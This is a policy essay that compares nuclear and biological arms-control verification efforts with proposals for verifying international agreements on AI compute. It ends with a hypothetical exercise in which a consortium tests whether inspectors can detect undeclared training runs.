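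The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably show whether a country was breaking the rules, but that some combinations could provide useful information. They most often mentioned declarations and on-site inspections as measures to combine with others. They examined only five of the more than two million possible combinations of the 21 measures. Their mandate did not allow them to propose a complete system.

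Most of this work was done on paper, with two exceptions. The Netherlands and Canada held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and the United Kingdom held one at a small pharmaceutical plant. All three governments reported that the visits had not compromised commercial secrets, but the group as a whole wanted more work on protecting them. It also found that many measures would require an agreed list of dangerous organisms, which was hard to draw up.

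In the end, the group concluded that some of the measures "would contribute to strengthening" the convention. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, which is a little harsh, since the experts were clear about what single measures could not do. But they did not say how likely any combination of measures was to expose a violation, and a government would want to know that when deciding whether to open its laboratories.

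### How the protocol collapsed

In September 1994 the convention's parties met to consider the report and agreed to negotiate a protocol. Under their mandate, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), the negotiators were to consider the measures in the VEREX report where appropriate. So the research was used, but by Ward's account it had not changed the US government's view on whether the ban could be verified. The Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts and supported negotiations because it thought more openness could deter violations anyway.

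The mandate also covered definitions, which Russia wanted, and scientific cooperation, which mattered most to developing countries. Ward suspects that Russia wanted definitions narrow enough to protect illegal work of its own. The negotiators met for 24 sessions from 1995 to 2001 and still had more than 1,000 disputed passages in their draft, according to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022). Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador who had chaired VEREX and now chaired the talks, put forward a compromise text in 2001.

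On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol and said that no changes would help. In a speech that appears in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant facilities. He said governments would declare only some of their facilities, and inspectors would visit only some of those. He also feared that the protocol would put commercial secrets and research on defence against biological weapons at risk.

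Mahley's argument about numbers is strong. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 1,000 of them and receives 20 random visits a year. Each declared facility has a 2% chance of a visit each year, and a government with a secret programme could use one of the 9,000 undeclared ones. The draft also provided for investigations of specific suspicions, which would not depend on chance, but someone would first need a reason for suspicion. The United States may also have contributed to the weakness it complained of. The Arms Control Association reported before the collapse that critics thought Washington was trying to limit the number of facilities covered to protect its laboratories and industry.

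Accounts differ on whether the protocol could have succeeded if the United States had not rejected it. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, point out that more than 50 of about 55 negotiating states had just backed Tóth's text as the basis for a decision. Ward replies that the talks would have failed anyway because some states were holding out for concessions. In May 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and four other countries had indeed asked to return to the old draft. States can agree to use a text as a basis without accepting it, so Ward may be right, but the American decision ended the talks before anyone could find out.

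Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the talks as diplomats, say other major powers shared some of Washington's concerns. They propose a second VEREX to reassess the old measures and examine new ones, such as tracing the origin of microbes. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) puts compliance and verification back on the agenda, more than 30 years after the VEREX experts finished their work.

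### Conditions that may have mattered

Four conditions might explain why negotiators adopted the seismologists' system while the biological protocol failed.

| Condition | Group of Scientific Experts | VEREX | The partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival powers took part | Yes | Yes | Not since 2017 |
| The group tested a working system | Yes, three times worldwide | No, apart from two national trial inspections | Partly, in exercises and measurement campaigns |
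| It reported to a body that could start negotiations | Yes | Yes | No |
| The main powers wanted a treaty when it was time to decide | Yes, in 1996 | Not the United States in 2001 | No negotiation at present |

Both earlier groups included rivals and reported to a body that could start negotiations. These shared conditions may be necessary, but they cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Testing and political will might explain it, as might differences the table leaves out. The seismologists had 20 years, while the biologists had eight weeks of meetings. Distant instruments can also record an explosion, whereas a small laboratory may show no outward sign of its work.

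Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and the two groups cover only two of those combinations. If the United States had wanted the biological protocol in 2001, the lack of tests might not have mattered. If biologists had tested a complete inspection system for ten years, they might have persuaded Washington or confirmed its doubts.

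Testing and political will may also be connected. The test-ban talks took less than three years, partly because the seismic system was already running. The biological talks took more than six, long enough for a less sympathetic American administration to take office. If political support for a treaty tends to be brief, research could plausibly help by letting negotiators finish in time. However, the test-ban negotiators also had a simpler task.

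### The partnership by the same tests

Like the seismologists' group, the partnership has been willing to try things out and publish what went wrong. The failures at Jülich were as instructive as the seismologists' lost messages of 1984. But the seismologists fixed their design and tested it again with most of the equipment a treaty would need, on the kind of waves that equipment would have to record, while the partners have rehearsed only parts of an inspection, using substitutes for a warhead.

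The partnership is weaker on the other conditions. Soviet experts helped design the seismic system, so Moscow could not later dismiss it as foreign work, as Russia now threatens to do with warhead verification. The Conference on Disarmament's mandate made it easier for governments to pay for stations and tests over many years, according to Dahlman. The partnership has no comparable mandate, and its members can let the work lapse without explanation. The UN group that starts in 2027 will report to the General Assembly, which partly fills this gap, though without Russia.

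The lack of a treaty after 12 years is weak evidence about the quality of the partnership's work. In 1988, the Group of Scientific Experts had also worked for 12 years without a treaty. It had completed one worldwide test, and negotiations were still six years away. Its work later proved useful, mainly because the Cold War ended, but an observer in 1988 might reasonably have called it useless.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle than age. Under the test-ban treaty, governments receive the seismic data and each judges it for itself, which avoids a dispute over what counts as proof. Disarming states will not share detailed measurements of their warheads, so other governments would have to accept a green light from an information barrier. The partners therefore have to get rivals to agree beforehand on a machine and what its result means, which the seismologists never had to do.

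## Who is preparing to verify agreements on AI

AI verification means methods one state could use to check whether another is complying with agreed rules on developing or using AI. About 15 engineers worldwide were working full-time on the technology in August 2026, according to Tom Milton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that builds such technology, and he was arguing for more public funding, so he had an interest in the figure being low. But Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, also describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money.

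On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They wrote in their letter that the world currently lacks such tools (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

### What states would have to check

Developers train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which run for months in large data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on computing at this scale so that inspectors can leave smaller users alone. They divide the problem into four tasks:

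- confirm that a state's models, and what those models produce, came from the computing work it declared
- confirm that the declared models, data and code meet the agreement's requirements, for example by passing a test of whether a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction
- confirm that known data centres did nothing beyond their declared work
- confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do forbidden work together

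The last task is the equivalent of verification of absence, and success with the other three would not help much with it.

The host of an AI inspection also has secrets to protect. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. In this respect, a leak would be worse than one from a warhead inspection, because someone who learned a warhead's design would still need plutonium to build one. AI inspectors therefore need something like an information barrier.

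Many proposed rules depend on a threshold for computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement could set the threshold as a total number of calculations or as the speed at which chips can perform them. Neither measures danger directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a training threshold as a proxy because AI safety is too poorly understood to support a more precise rule. Baker and colleagues warn that checking compliance with a technical rule does not show whether the rule reduces the risk.

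### Chips, cables, meters and people

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six methods. Three use hardware:

- Security features built into AI chips could log what the chips do, for confidential analysis later.
- Network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, could look for differences from the declared work.
- Sensors could measure physical quantities such as power use, from which inspectors could estimate how much computing a data centre has done.

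The others rely on people. Staff could report violations through whistleblower programmes, inspectors could interview them, and intelligence agencies could gather their own evidence.

To check declared work, inspectors could rerun a random part of it on computers that both sides trust. Suppose the host has falsified 1% of its records and the inspectors rerun 300 of them. If a rerun always exposes a false record, their chance of catching at least one is:

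1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This is much easier than authenticating 102 warheads. But two runs of the same model can give slightly different results, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order, so inspectors have to distinguish these differences from cheating.

Rerunning declared work would not reveal work that the host had left out. For that, inspectors could compare two totals:

undeclared computing = computing estimated from the sensors − computing needed for the declared work

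If the estimate for a data centre with 100,000 chips is uncertain by 5%, the host might hide the work of 5,000 chips, which is enough to count as large-scale computing under Baker and colleagues' definition. Deferred verification of nuclear material has the same weakness.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every obstacle they identified, and think any of the six methods could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully. However, they expect states could get around the hardware methods until research advances substantially, and nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work, because a government that wanted to cheat would presumably choose loyal staff.

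### From papers to prototypes

Universities, think tanks and non-profits have done much of the work and borrowed heavily from arms control. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews how verification worked under three types of nuclear agreement. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines the IAEA's methods one at a time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also draws on chemical weapons inspections, but cautions that each comparison has significant limits.

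Some papers from 2026 address narrower problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, even if there is no processor that both sides trust. This would provide evidence about known data centres, but the paper does not address hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* covers ways to track chips, including inspections and export controls. It assesses only their technical feasibility, not objections about cost, law or sovereignty.

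*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a harder case, in which states agree to limit AI research itself. It also acknowledges that publishing such work could give a guide to people who want to evade the rules.

A few teams have begun to build equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with rerunning the computations. Amodo is also working on memory wipes, which could help show that a chip is not storing a hidden model.

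Lucid Computing, a startup, runs the other project and has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, a group of experts who play the attackers, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a stronger test than the one at Jülich, where it seems nobody was assigned to divert plutonium. But it covers only a few racks, far fewer than in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

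*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a chip draws reveals what the chip is doing. The researchers used Amodo's equipment to record the current of an H200 during training, inference (the ordinary use of a finished model) and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, they hid training inside declared inference. An agreement might let a company run its existing models but not train a more powerful one, so inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference. The approach resembles template systems for warheads, and the paper cites a review of them. Including concealed training made the test more useful, but it used only one type of chip, and a state could spend months looking for a better disguise.

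The teams have started to coordinate. Cankaya reports on a two-day workshop in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. About 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits attended. They mostly agreed that in a minimal system, the host would declare its work, and inspectors would check it with devices attached outside the chips and a small, secure computing cluster that lets very little data out.

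The participants disagreed about how much a finished system would influence political leaders. Some thought it would weaken the argument that an arms race is inevitable. Others thought governments currently value faster AI progress too much for verification alone to change their minds. Supporters and critics of the partnership disagree about much the same thing.

### Estimates of time and cost

The most detailed estimate of readiness comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. It rates several kinds of agreement:

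| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

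For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose monitoring hardware together with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. This second centre could test secret models and release only the results. They expect this could be possible "within a few years", so it may take less than five years.

They also made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries will use AI for secret work. This makes the technical part of the estimate more credible. The time rivals would need to agree on the monitoring hardware is harder to know.

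The estimate also depends on "serious effort", which has hardly begun. Milton counts fewer than a dozen projects worldwide and estimates total spending on technical research into verifying international agreements at less than £15 million, possibly as little as £5 million. He thinks a £10 million project would give Britain the lead. That would be cheap for a government, but it doesn't include the cost of equipping the world's data centres.

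If a serious effort started in 2027 and took the full five years, the system would be ready in 2032. Some AI developers expect very powerful AI much sooner. Milton quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as suggesting that it might be only one to two years away, though Amodei said he could be wrong and wished it were five to ten. He also said that an enforceable agreement with rival countries to slow down would be very hard to reach. If his estimate is right, the first agreements would have to rely mainly on intelligence, interviews and whatever hardware was finished by then.

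### What government institutes test together

Governments have more people working on the related problem of testing what AI models can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, and China is not one of them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

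The network held its first joint testing exercise in November 2024. In the second, published in February 2025, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which plan their own actions and use tools to carry out tasks. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, so the United States was the only one of the ten current members not listed as a participant.

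The participants tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) identifies the EU's AI Office as one of them. UK AISI explains that the participants' main aim was to improve the tests and develop common practices. They therefore did not decide whether any model was safe enough to release.

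Common practices matter because testers can easily get different results from the same agent. An agent may succeed more often if it has better tools, more time or several attempts. Even with identical settings, testers can disagree by chance. Suppose an agreement requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds at more than 25% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a model's true rate is 20%. If two institutes each test it on 50 randomly chosen tasks, there is about a 30% chance that one will put it above the limit and the other will not. With 500 tasks each, the chance falls below 1%.

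This work is mainly relevant to the second of Baker and colleagues' four tasks. An institute can establish that a model passed a test, but this does not show that the developer is running the same model in its data centres or has no others. A state might present a harmless model for testing and keep a more dangerous one, much as a nuclear-armed state might present a dummy warhead.

The United States has remained active in the network. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted members in San Diego in December 2025, and they reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government body, but it suggests that rivals may not accept the network's tests as neutral.

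### Contacts between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Before President Trump met President Xi again in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

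Such an exchange could give both countries' experts a common vocabulary. It would not be verification, because each government would still test its own companies' models and could report whatever it liked.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be very hard to check because outsiders cannot watch an army's command posts. Harack and colleagues give rules on AI-enabled weapons their lowest rating for similar reasons. Trump also rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

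A 2026 article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that mutually binding agreements with effective enforcement are probably impossible for now. It proposes that the two countries instead work on AI safety in parallel.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined what research could be shared between rivals. Siddiqui also co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers published together on 24 November. They examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust, though they say this will need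 more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

The joint paper is notable because China has few specialists in this field. Participants in the Berkeley workshop concluded that mainland China had an emerging AI safety community but essentially nobody working on treaty verification. One paper does not change that, but it gives Chinese researchers a part in the discussion before anyone has settled on a design. By contrast, Russia and China were only observers while the partnership was building its 14-step model.

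### Is there an AI version of the partnership?

There appears to be no AI body modelled on the partnership, nor any published proposal to create one. Several existing ideas resemble parts of it.

Milton's proposal is the closest to the partnership, though he does not mention it. He wants the British government to bring together other governments, AI developers and verification researchers to plan joint research programmes. Britain would also host experiments in which experts from industry and governments try to defeat the latest verification tools. His precedents are the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions, and the mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites around 1990.

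The AI companies' employees also asked for an international effort but did not say which countries should take part or who should run it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a larger role for the government institutes under a treaty. The treaty would require developers whose models exceeded a computing threshold to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of institutes would oversee the audits. Unlike the partnership, the institutes would be enforcing a treaty.

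Milton hopes that governments will run the first international experiments in 2027 and make verification a central topic at that year's AI summit in Geneva.

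## Would a research consortium of this kind work for AI?

An AI research consortium would bring states and institutions together to study and test verification, without binding commitments or inspection rights. The case for one rests on four premises:

1. Verification tools take longer to build than political openings last.
2. States can start the research without committing themselves to an agreement.
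3. States without frontier AI (the most advanced models) can contribute, and they need to trust the result.
4. Joint exercises reveal flaws that papers miss.

If all four premises are true, states that might one day want an agreement on AI have good reason to start researching verification now and to do it together. The nuclear record supports some premises better than others.

### Slow tools and short openings

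The test-ban negotiations lasted less than three years. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on computing in data centres after five years of serious effort. If that effort began only when AI talks of similar length opened, the tools would be ready more than two years after the talks ended.

Openings for talks on AI have also been brief. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more, according to Bucknall and colleagues. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a gap of about two years in official talks.

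An AI agreement may be possible before verification tools are finished, but it would probably be narrower or harder to reach. The British government concedes that cruder tools can be enough for warheads if governments are willing, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technical methods that are not ready. But inspections require more access, and Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that every additional measure of assurance may expose information of strategic value. A government that would accept a sealed device in its data centres might refuse to let a rival's engineers walk around them.

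### Research without commitments

About 30 states joined the partnership, which shows that states will take part in such research. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the less risky areas of AI safety for rivals to study together. A better way to measure how much computing power a training run used, for example, would probably not make anyone's models more capable.

A consortium that makes few demands may not achieve much. Governments can ignore the partnership's findings, and Russia objects that preparing verification methods early prejudges the terms of a later treaty.

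A consortium could ask for small, specific commitments that leave the terms of a treaty open. One member might lend a data centre for two months, and all of them might agree to publish the results even if they were embarrassing. Members could also test several competing designs, which would partly address Russia's complaint. The second premise is true, but a consortium that relied on goodwill alone would probably produce mainly papers.

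### What other states can offer

States without nuclear weapons have contributed to verification research. Sweden proposed the seismic experts' group, Norway rehearsed inspections with Britain, and Belgium provided the plutonium for the measurements in Mol. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* makes a similar case for Australia, which has no leading AI developer to favour during an inspection and no advanced AI programme that stolen secrets could improve. It also has 160 data centres where researchers could try out equipment.

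It is less obvious that these states need to trust the result. The United States and China could make a bilateral agreement and send only their own inspectors, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Daley uses a bilateral agreement as his main example, but adds that a real one would need help from other states that host the relevant chips and cloud services. Those states would have to let the equipment in, so they would want to know that it was safe and its results were fair.

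A country with no AI developer is not necessarily neutral. The Lowy Institute's article accepts that Beijing is unlikely to trust Australia as much as Washington does, because Australia is an American ally. A consortium made up mainly of American allies might do excellent technical work that China would not accept.

### Exercises and papers

The premise that practical tests reveal flaws has the best support. An unchecked laptop and a frozen camera contributed to the failure at Jülich, and stray neutrons from the next bunker caused a false alarm at Menzingen. In their second worldwide test, the seismologists found that their four data centres often produced different results. The VEREX experts worked mostly on paper, so they had far fewer chances to find such flaws.

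One could object that a company can find such flaws faster without 30 governments. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the company's 18-month project, which uses 16 chips. A government-funded institute will try to fake power readings, send data over hidden network routes and tamper with the hardware.

Such a project can show whether equipment withstands an attack, but not whether inspectors from rival countries would interpret the evidence in the same way. China also has no particular reason to accept a European institute's verdict. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, explains that verification becomes harder when somebody else controls the system, because this adds problems of trust to the technical ones. A joint exercise can test for both the technical problems and the problems of trust.

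### Does the conclusion follow?

The first premise supports early research by anyone, including a single government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a verification project at a US Department of Energy national laboratory, with help from the chip designer Nvidia under a defence contract. It also suggests considering work with similar projects abroad. Such a laboratory would probably move faster than a group of 30 states and could use classified knowledge.

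The main reason to involve other states is trust. Bucknall and colleagues argue that states are more likely to use verification methods they helped develop. A sensible division of labour would be for laboratories and companies to build the tools, and for the consortium to choose which ones to test and let its members attack them.

Choosing what to verify would be useful in itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* attributes the field's slow progress partly to the lack of a shared vision, and Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims about AI matter most to them. The partnership began with a similar gap. In *10 Years of Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Bufford (2024) recalls that there was no internationally agreed set of concepts and tools for the agreements that states were likely to negotiate.

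Even if all four premises hold, the research will be wasted if no two rivals ever want an agreement. Daley is right that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. The research is best seen as insurance, and it would be cheap at the £10 million Milton estimates for a leading national project.

### Companies own the systems

A government can lend its own weapons facility for an exercise. A consortium of governments working on AI could have nothing to inspect, because private companies own many of the models and data centres that inspectors would check.

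Some people inside the companies are sympathetic. By a later count, 1,386 employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement on pacing AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. But their signatures do not commit their employers to opening a data centre.

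The companies also have little commercial reason to build tools for a treaty. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific problems had received little or no work by early 2025. Inspectors would have to assume that chip designers, cloud providers and users were working together to deceive them on a government's orders, and ordinary customers don't pay for protection against that. Public or charitable money therefore has to cover most of the cost.

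Companies want some of the same research. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, proof of which model is running could also protect a developer against tampering by insiders. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype. However, many proposed agreements would require evidence about training, which the report lists as a direction for future research.

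A consortium for AI could begin on publicly owned research clusters and invite companies to join later. The nuclear partnership offers a model for including outsiders, since NTI helps to run it but is not a government. The consortium should not wait too long to invite companies, because worries about commercial secrets helped to defeat the biological weapons protocol.

### Methods that age within months

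The partnership took three years to produce its first summary report. An AI consortium that took as long would be reporting on old chips. Even Lucid Computing's 18 months is a long time when developers keep changing their hardware and training methods.

International groups can work faster than the partnership. The network of government AI institutes planned and completed joint tests involving several governments within months, although these were easier to arrange because they dealt with models and did not require anyone to inspect a data centre. The consortium could let any five or six members run an exercise without waiting for the rest.

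Some results would also outlast the equipment. Lucid Computing expects its attack methods, record formats and rules for publication to remain useful whichever claims a future agreement covers. Procedures for settling disputes between hosts and inspectors would probably remain useful too. Tools that depend on a particular chip would need retesting with each new generation of chips.

### Joint work could expose secrets

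Bucknall and colleagues describe two ways cooperation could go wrong. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security weaknesses. A country that helped to develop a verification tool might hide a backdoor in it and later use the backdoor to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws.

Openness can also help attackers if a team publishes a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Lucid Computing plans to fix all serious vulnerabilities found in each round of tests. A consortium could set a deadline for repairs before publication, but the deadline would need to be firm, or members could use unfinished repairs as a reason never to publish.

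Daley points to a harder problem, which is that better AI analysis helps inspectors detect cheating but also lets them infer more about everything else in their records. Next year's software might be able to work out a model's design from a power recording that reveals nothing important this year. Members could reduce this risk by deleting raw recordings after an agreed period, but then they couldn't re-examine an old dispute.

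### If Washington or Beijing stays away

The partnership has at least had the United States as a member, whereas an AI consortium might have neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Their Washington summit in September 2026 ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that after an earlier summit in May, Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result, but Washington had issued no matching statement.

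Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the US and Chinese governments want to keep talking despite accusations of AI theft. But the planned channel for AI incidents requires much less of them than letting foreign inspectors near their chips.

If a joint exercise is too ambitious, the United States and China could run parallel ones. A Tsinghua University scholar, whose views are summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic but supports joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. The Carnegie Endowment's proposal for parallel work includes some sharing of testing methods. The two countries' 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons is a precedent. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, neither country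 made its own policy depend on the other's.

In a parallel version of an exercise, the consortium would publish a script, and both countries would follow it in their own data centres and compare results. Either country could hide its failures, so this would build less trust than working together, but it would still show whether both countries' engineers could make the same method work.

Researchers can cooperate more closely than their governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. Such collaboration may be enough for technical work on sensors and software, but it will not help if one government expects a lasting lead in AI, because, as Daley explains, warning its rival would weaken that lead.

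### An excuse for delay

Egypt and Cuba cited no case in which verification research delayed disarmament, but delay could do more damage with AI because models will keep improving while the experts work. A government could join a consortium, cite its membership as evidence of action for three years, and then face a much harder problem.

If the members published a list each year of the rules they could already check, and how accurately, a reluctant government would find it harder to claim that it was waiting for the scientists. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons also shows that governments can make some promises before anyone can verify them. Neither the list nor this precedent would force a government to act.

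### Five ways to organise the work

The partnership is only one possible model. The UN row below describes the nuclear expert group that starts work in 2027, and the bilateral row draws on the UK-Norway Initiative and the American-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment.

| Form | Membership | Mandate | Speed | Access to real systems | Dependence on one sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partnership | About 30 states and the EU; no Russia or China | Voluntary; members set the programme | Three years to the first summary report | Real plutonium, but no warheads | High: the State Department runs it with NTI |
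| Seismic experts' group | States from both Cold War blocs | From the Geneva disarmament conference | Eight years to the first worldwide test | Real stations and earthquakes | Low: many governments ran stations |
| UN-mandated expert group | 21 experts | From the General Assembly | Nearly four years from vote to report | None of its own | Low, but it needs UN money |
| Bilateral work between laboratories | Two states | Whatever both governments agree | About two years to the UK-Norway exercise | Potentially the best | Either government can end it |
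| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU; no China | Voluntary, for testing and measurement | Three joint tests in about eight months | Models, but not data centres | Moderate: the United States is influential, but Britain coordinates |

The seismic group has the best record, but it worked for 18 years before negotiations began. An AI consortium would do well to copy its mixed membership but work faster. The network of institutes works much faster and already employs people who know how to test models, though it would have to add hardware specialists and find a way to include China.

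A UN group could give the results more standing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* lists checks on computing power among the most promising approaches and discusses what multilateral bodies could do. But if members had to agree on every sentence, the group's report might leave out the failures, which are often the most useful part. A small consortium could run the exercises and send the results to the UN without asking it to approve them.

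The institutes' experience also shows what can happen when one government changes its mind. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how the United States turned away from AI governance in 2025 and renamed its AI Safety Institute. By December, the network had dropped "safety" from its name. But it kept working, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. A consortium would be safer if no government provided more than about a third of its money and another member could take over its administration.

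### A first-year exercise

The author devised the following exercise and its numbers to show what a consortium could find out in its first year. The host is a public research centre with 128 AI chips. Under a fictional agreement, it must declare each training run in advance and use only the declared data and computing power. Five states send inspectors. A separate team of chip and network specialists is assigned to cheat. It gets a month to prepare and has full control of the data centre during its runs.

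The exercise consists of 24 two-day training runs and takes about seven weeks. The centre's own staff carry out 12 runs honestly, and the other team cheats in the remaining 12. The runs come in random order, and the inspectors don't know how many of each to expect. A controller records mistakes but does not correct them.

Each run works like this:

1. The host loads its training code and data into a sealed cluster of 16 chips that both sides have examined. The inspectors cannot read what is inside.
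2. Every ten minutes, the host saves a copy of the half-trained model and publishes a hash of it. This divides the run into 288 segments that the host can no longer change unnoticed.
3. After the run, the inspectors choose 36 segments at random, and the sealed cluster repeats them. It has an eighth as many chips as the data centre, so it can repeat an eighth of the run in two days. It reveals only whether the results match and how much computing each segment needed.
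4. The inspectors compare this with readings from power sensors and network taps, and count the chips in the building.
5. They either give the run a clean report or refuse one.

Suppose the cheating team uses undeclared data in 20 of the 288 segments. The chance that 36 random checks include at least one of them is about 94%. The main purpose of the exercise is to find problems this calculation leaves out, such as a badly placed sensor or a misunderstanding about what counts as a match. If the inspectors do much worse than 94%, there is a problem of this kind.

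The team might instead use eight of the 128 chips, about 6% of the computing power, to train a second, secret model. The power sensors could miss this, since Lucid Computing aims for an error of up to 10% in its own estimates. But the declared run would slow down, with each segment taking the host about 10 minutes and 40 seconds instead of ten minutes. The team could hide the delay by declaring a slower run from the start. The inspectors would then have to notice that the sealed cluster needed less computing than the host had claimed.

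The exercise should also test whether the inspection leaks secrets, which NuDiVe could not do. For each run, the host picks one of eight model designs at random. Afterwards, a group of analysts receives everything the inspectors took away and tries to guess which design was used in each run. They would get about three of the 24 right by chance.

The members should publish the pass marks before the first run:

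| Measure | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs refused a clean report, out of 12 | 10 or more | 7 or fewer |
| Honest runs refused a clean report, out of 12 | 2 or fewer | 5 or more |
| Model designs guessed correctly, out of 24 | 5 or fewer | 8 or more |

Any result in between would be inconclusive. The second measure is necessary because inspectors could catch all 12 cheats by refusing every report, including the honest ones.

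Twelve cheating runs are enough to separate a good procedure from a poor one, but too few to measure either one's detection rate precisely. A procedure that catches 90% of cheats would reach the pass mark of ten about 89% of the time, while one that catches 60% would do so about 8% of the time. Eight or more correct guesses about the designs would happen by luck in fewer than one exercise in a hundred. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but both teams would learn as they went, so the members should also compare the early runs with the late ones.

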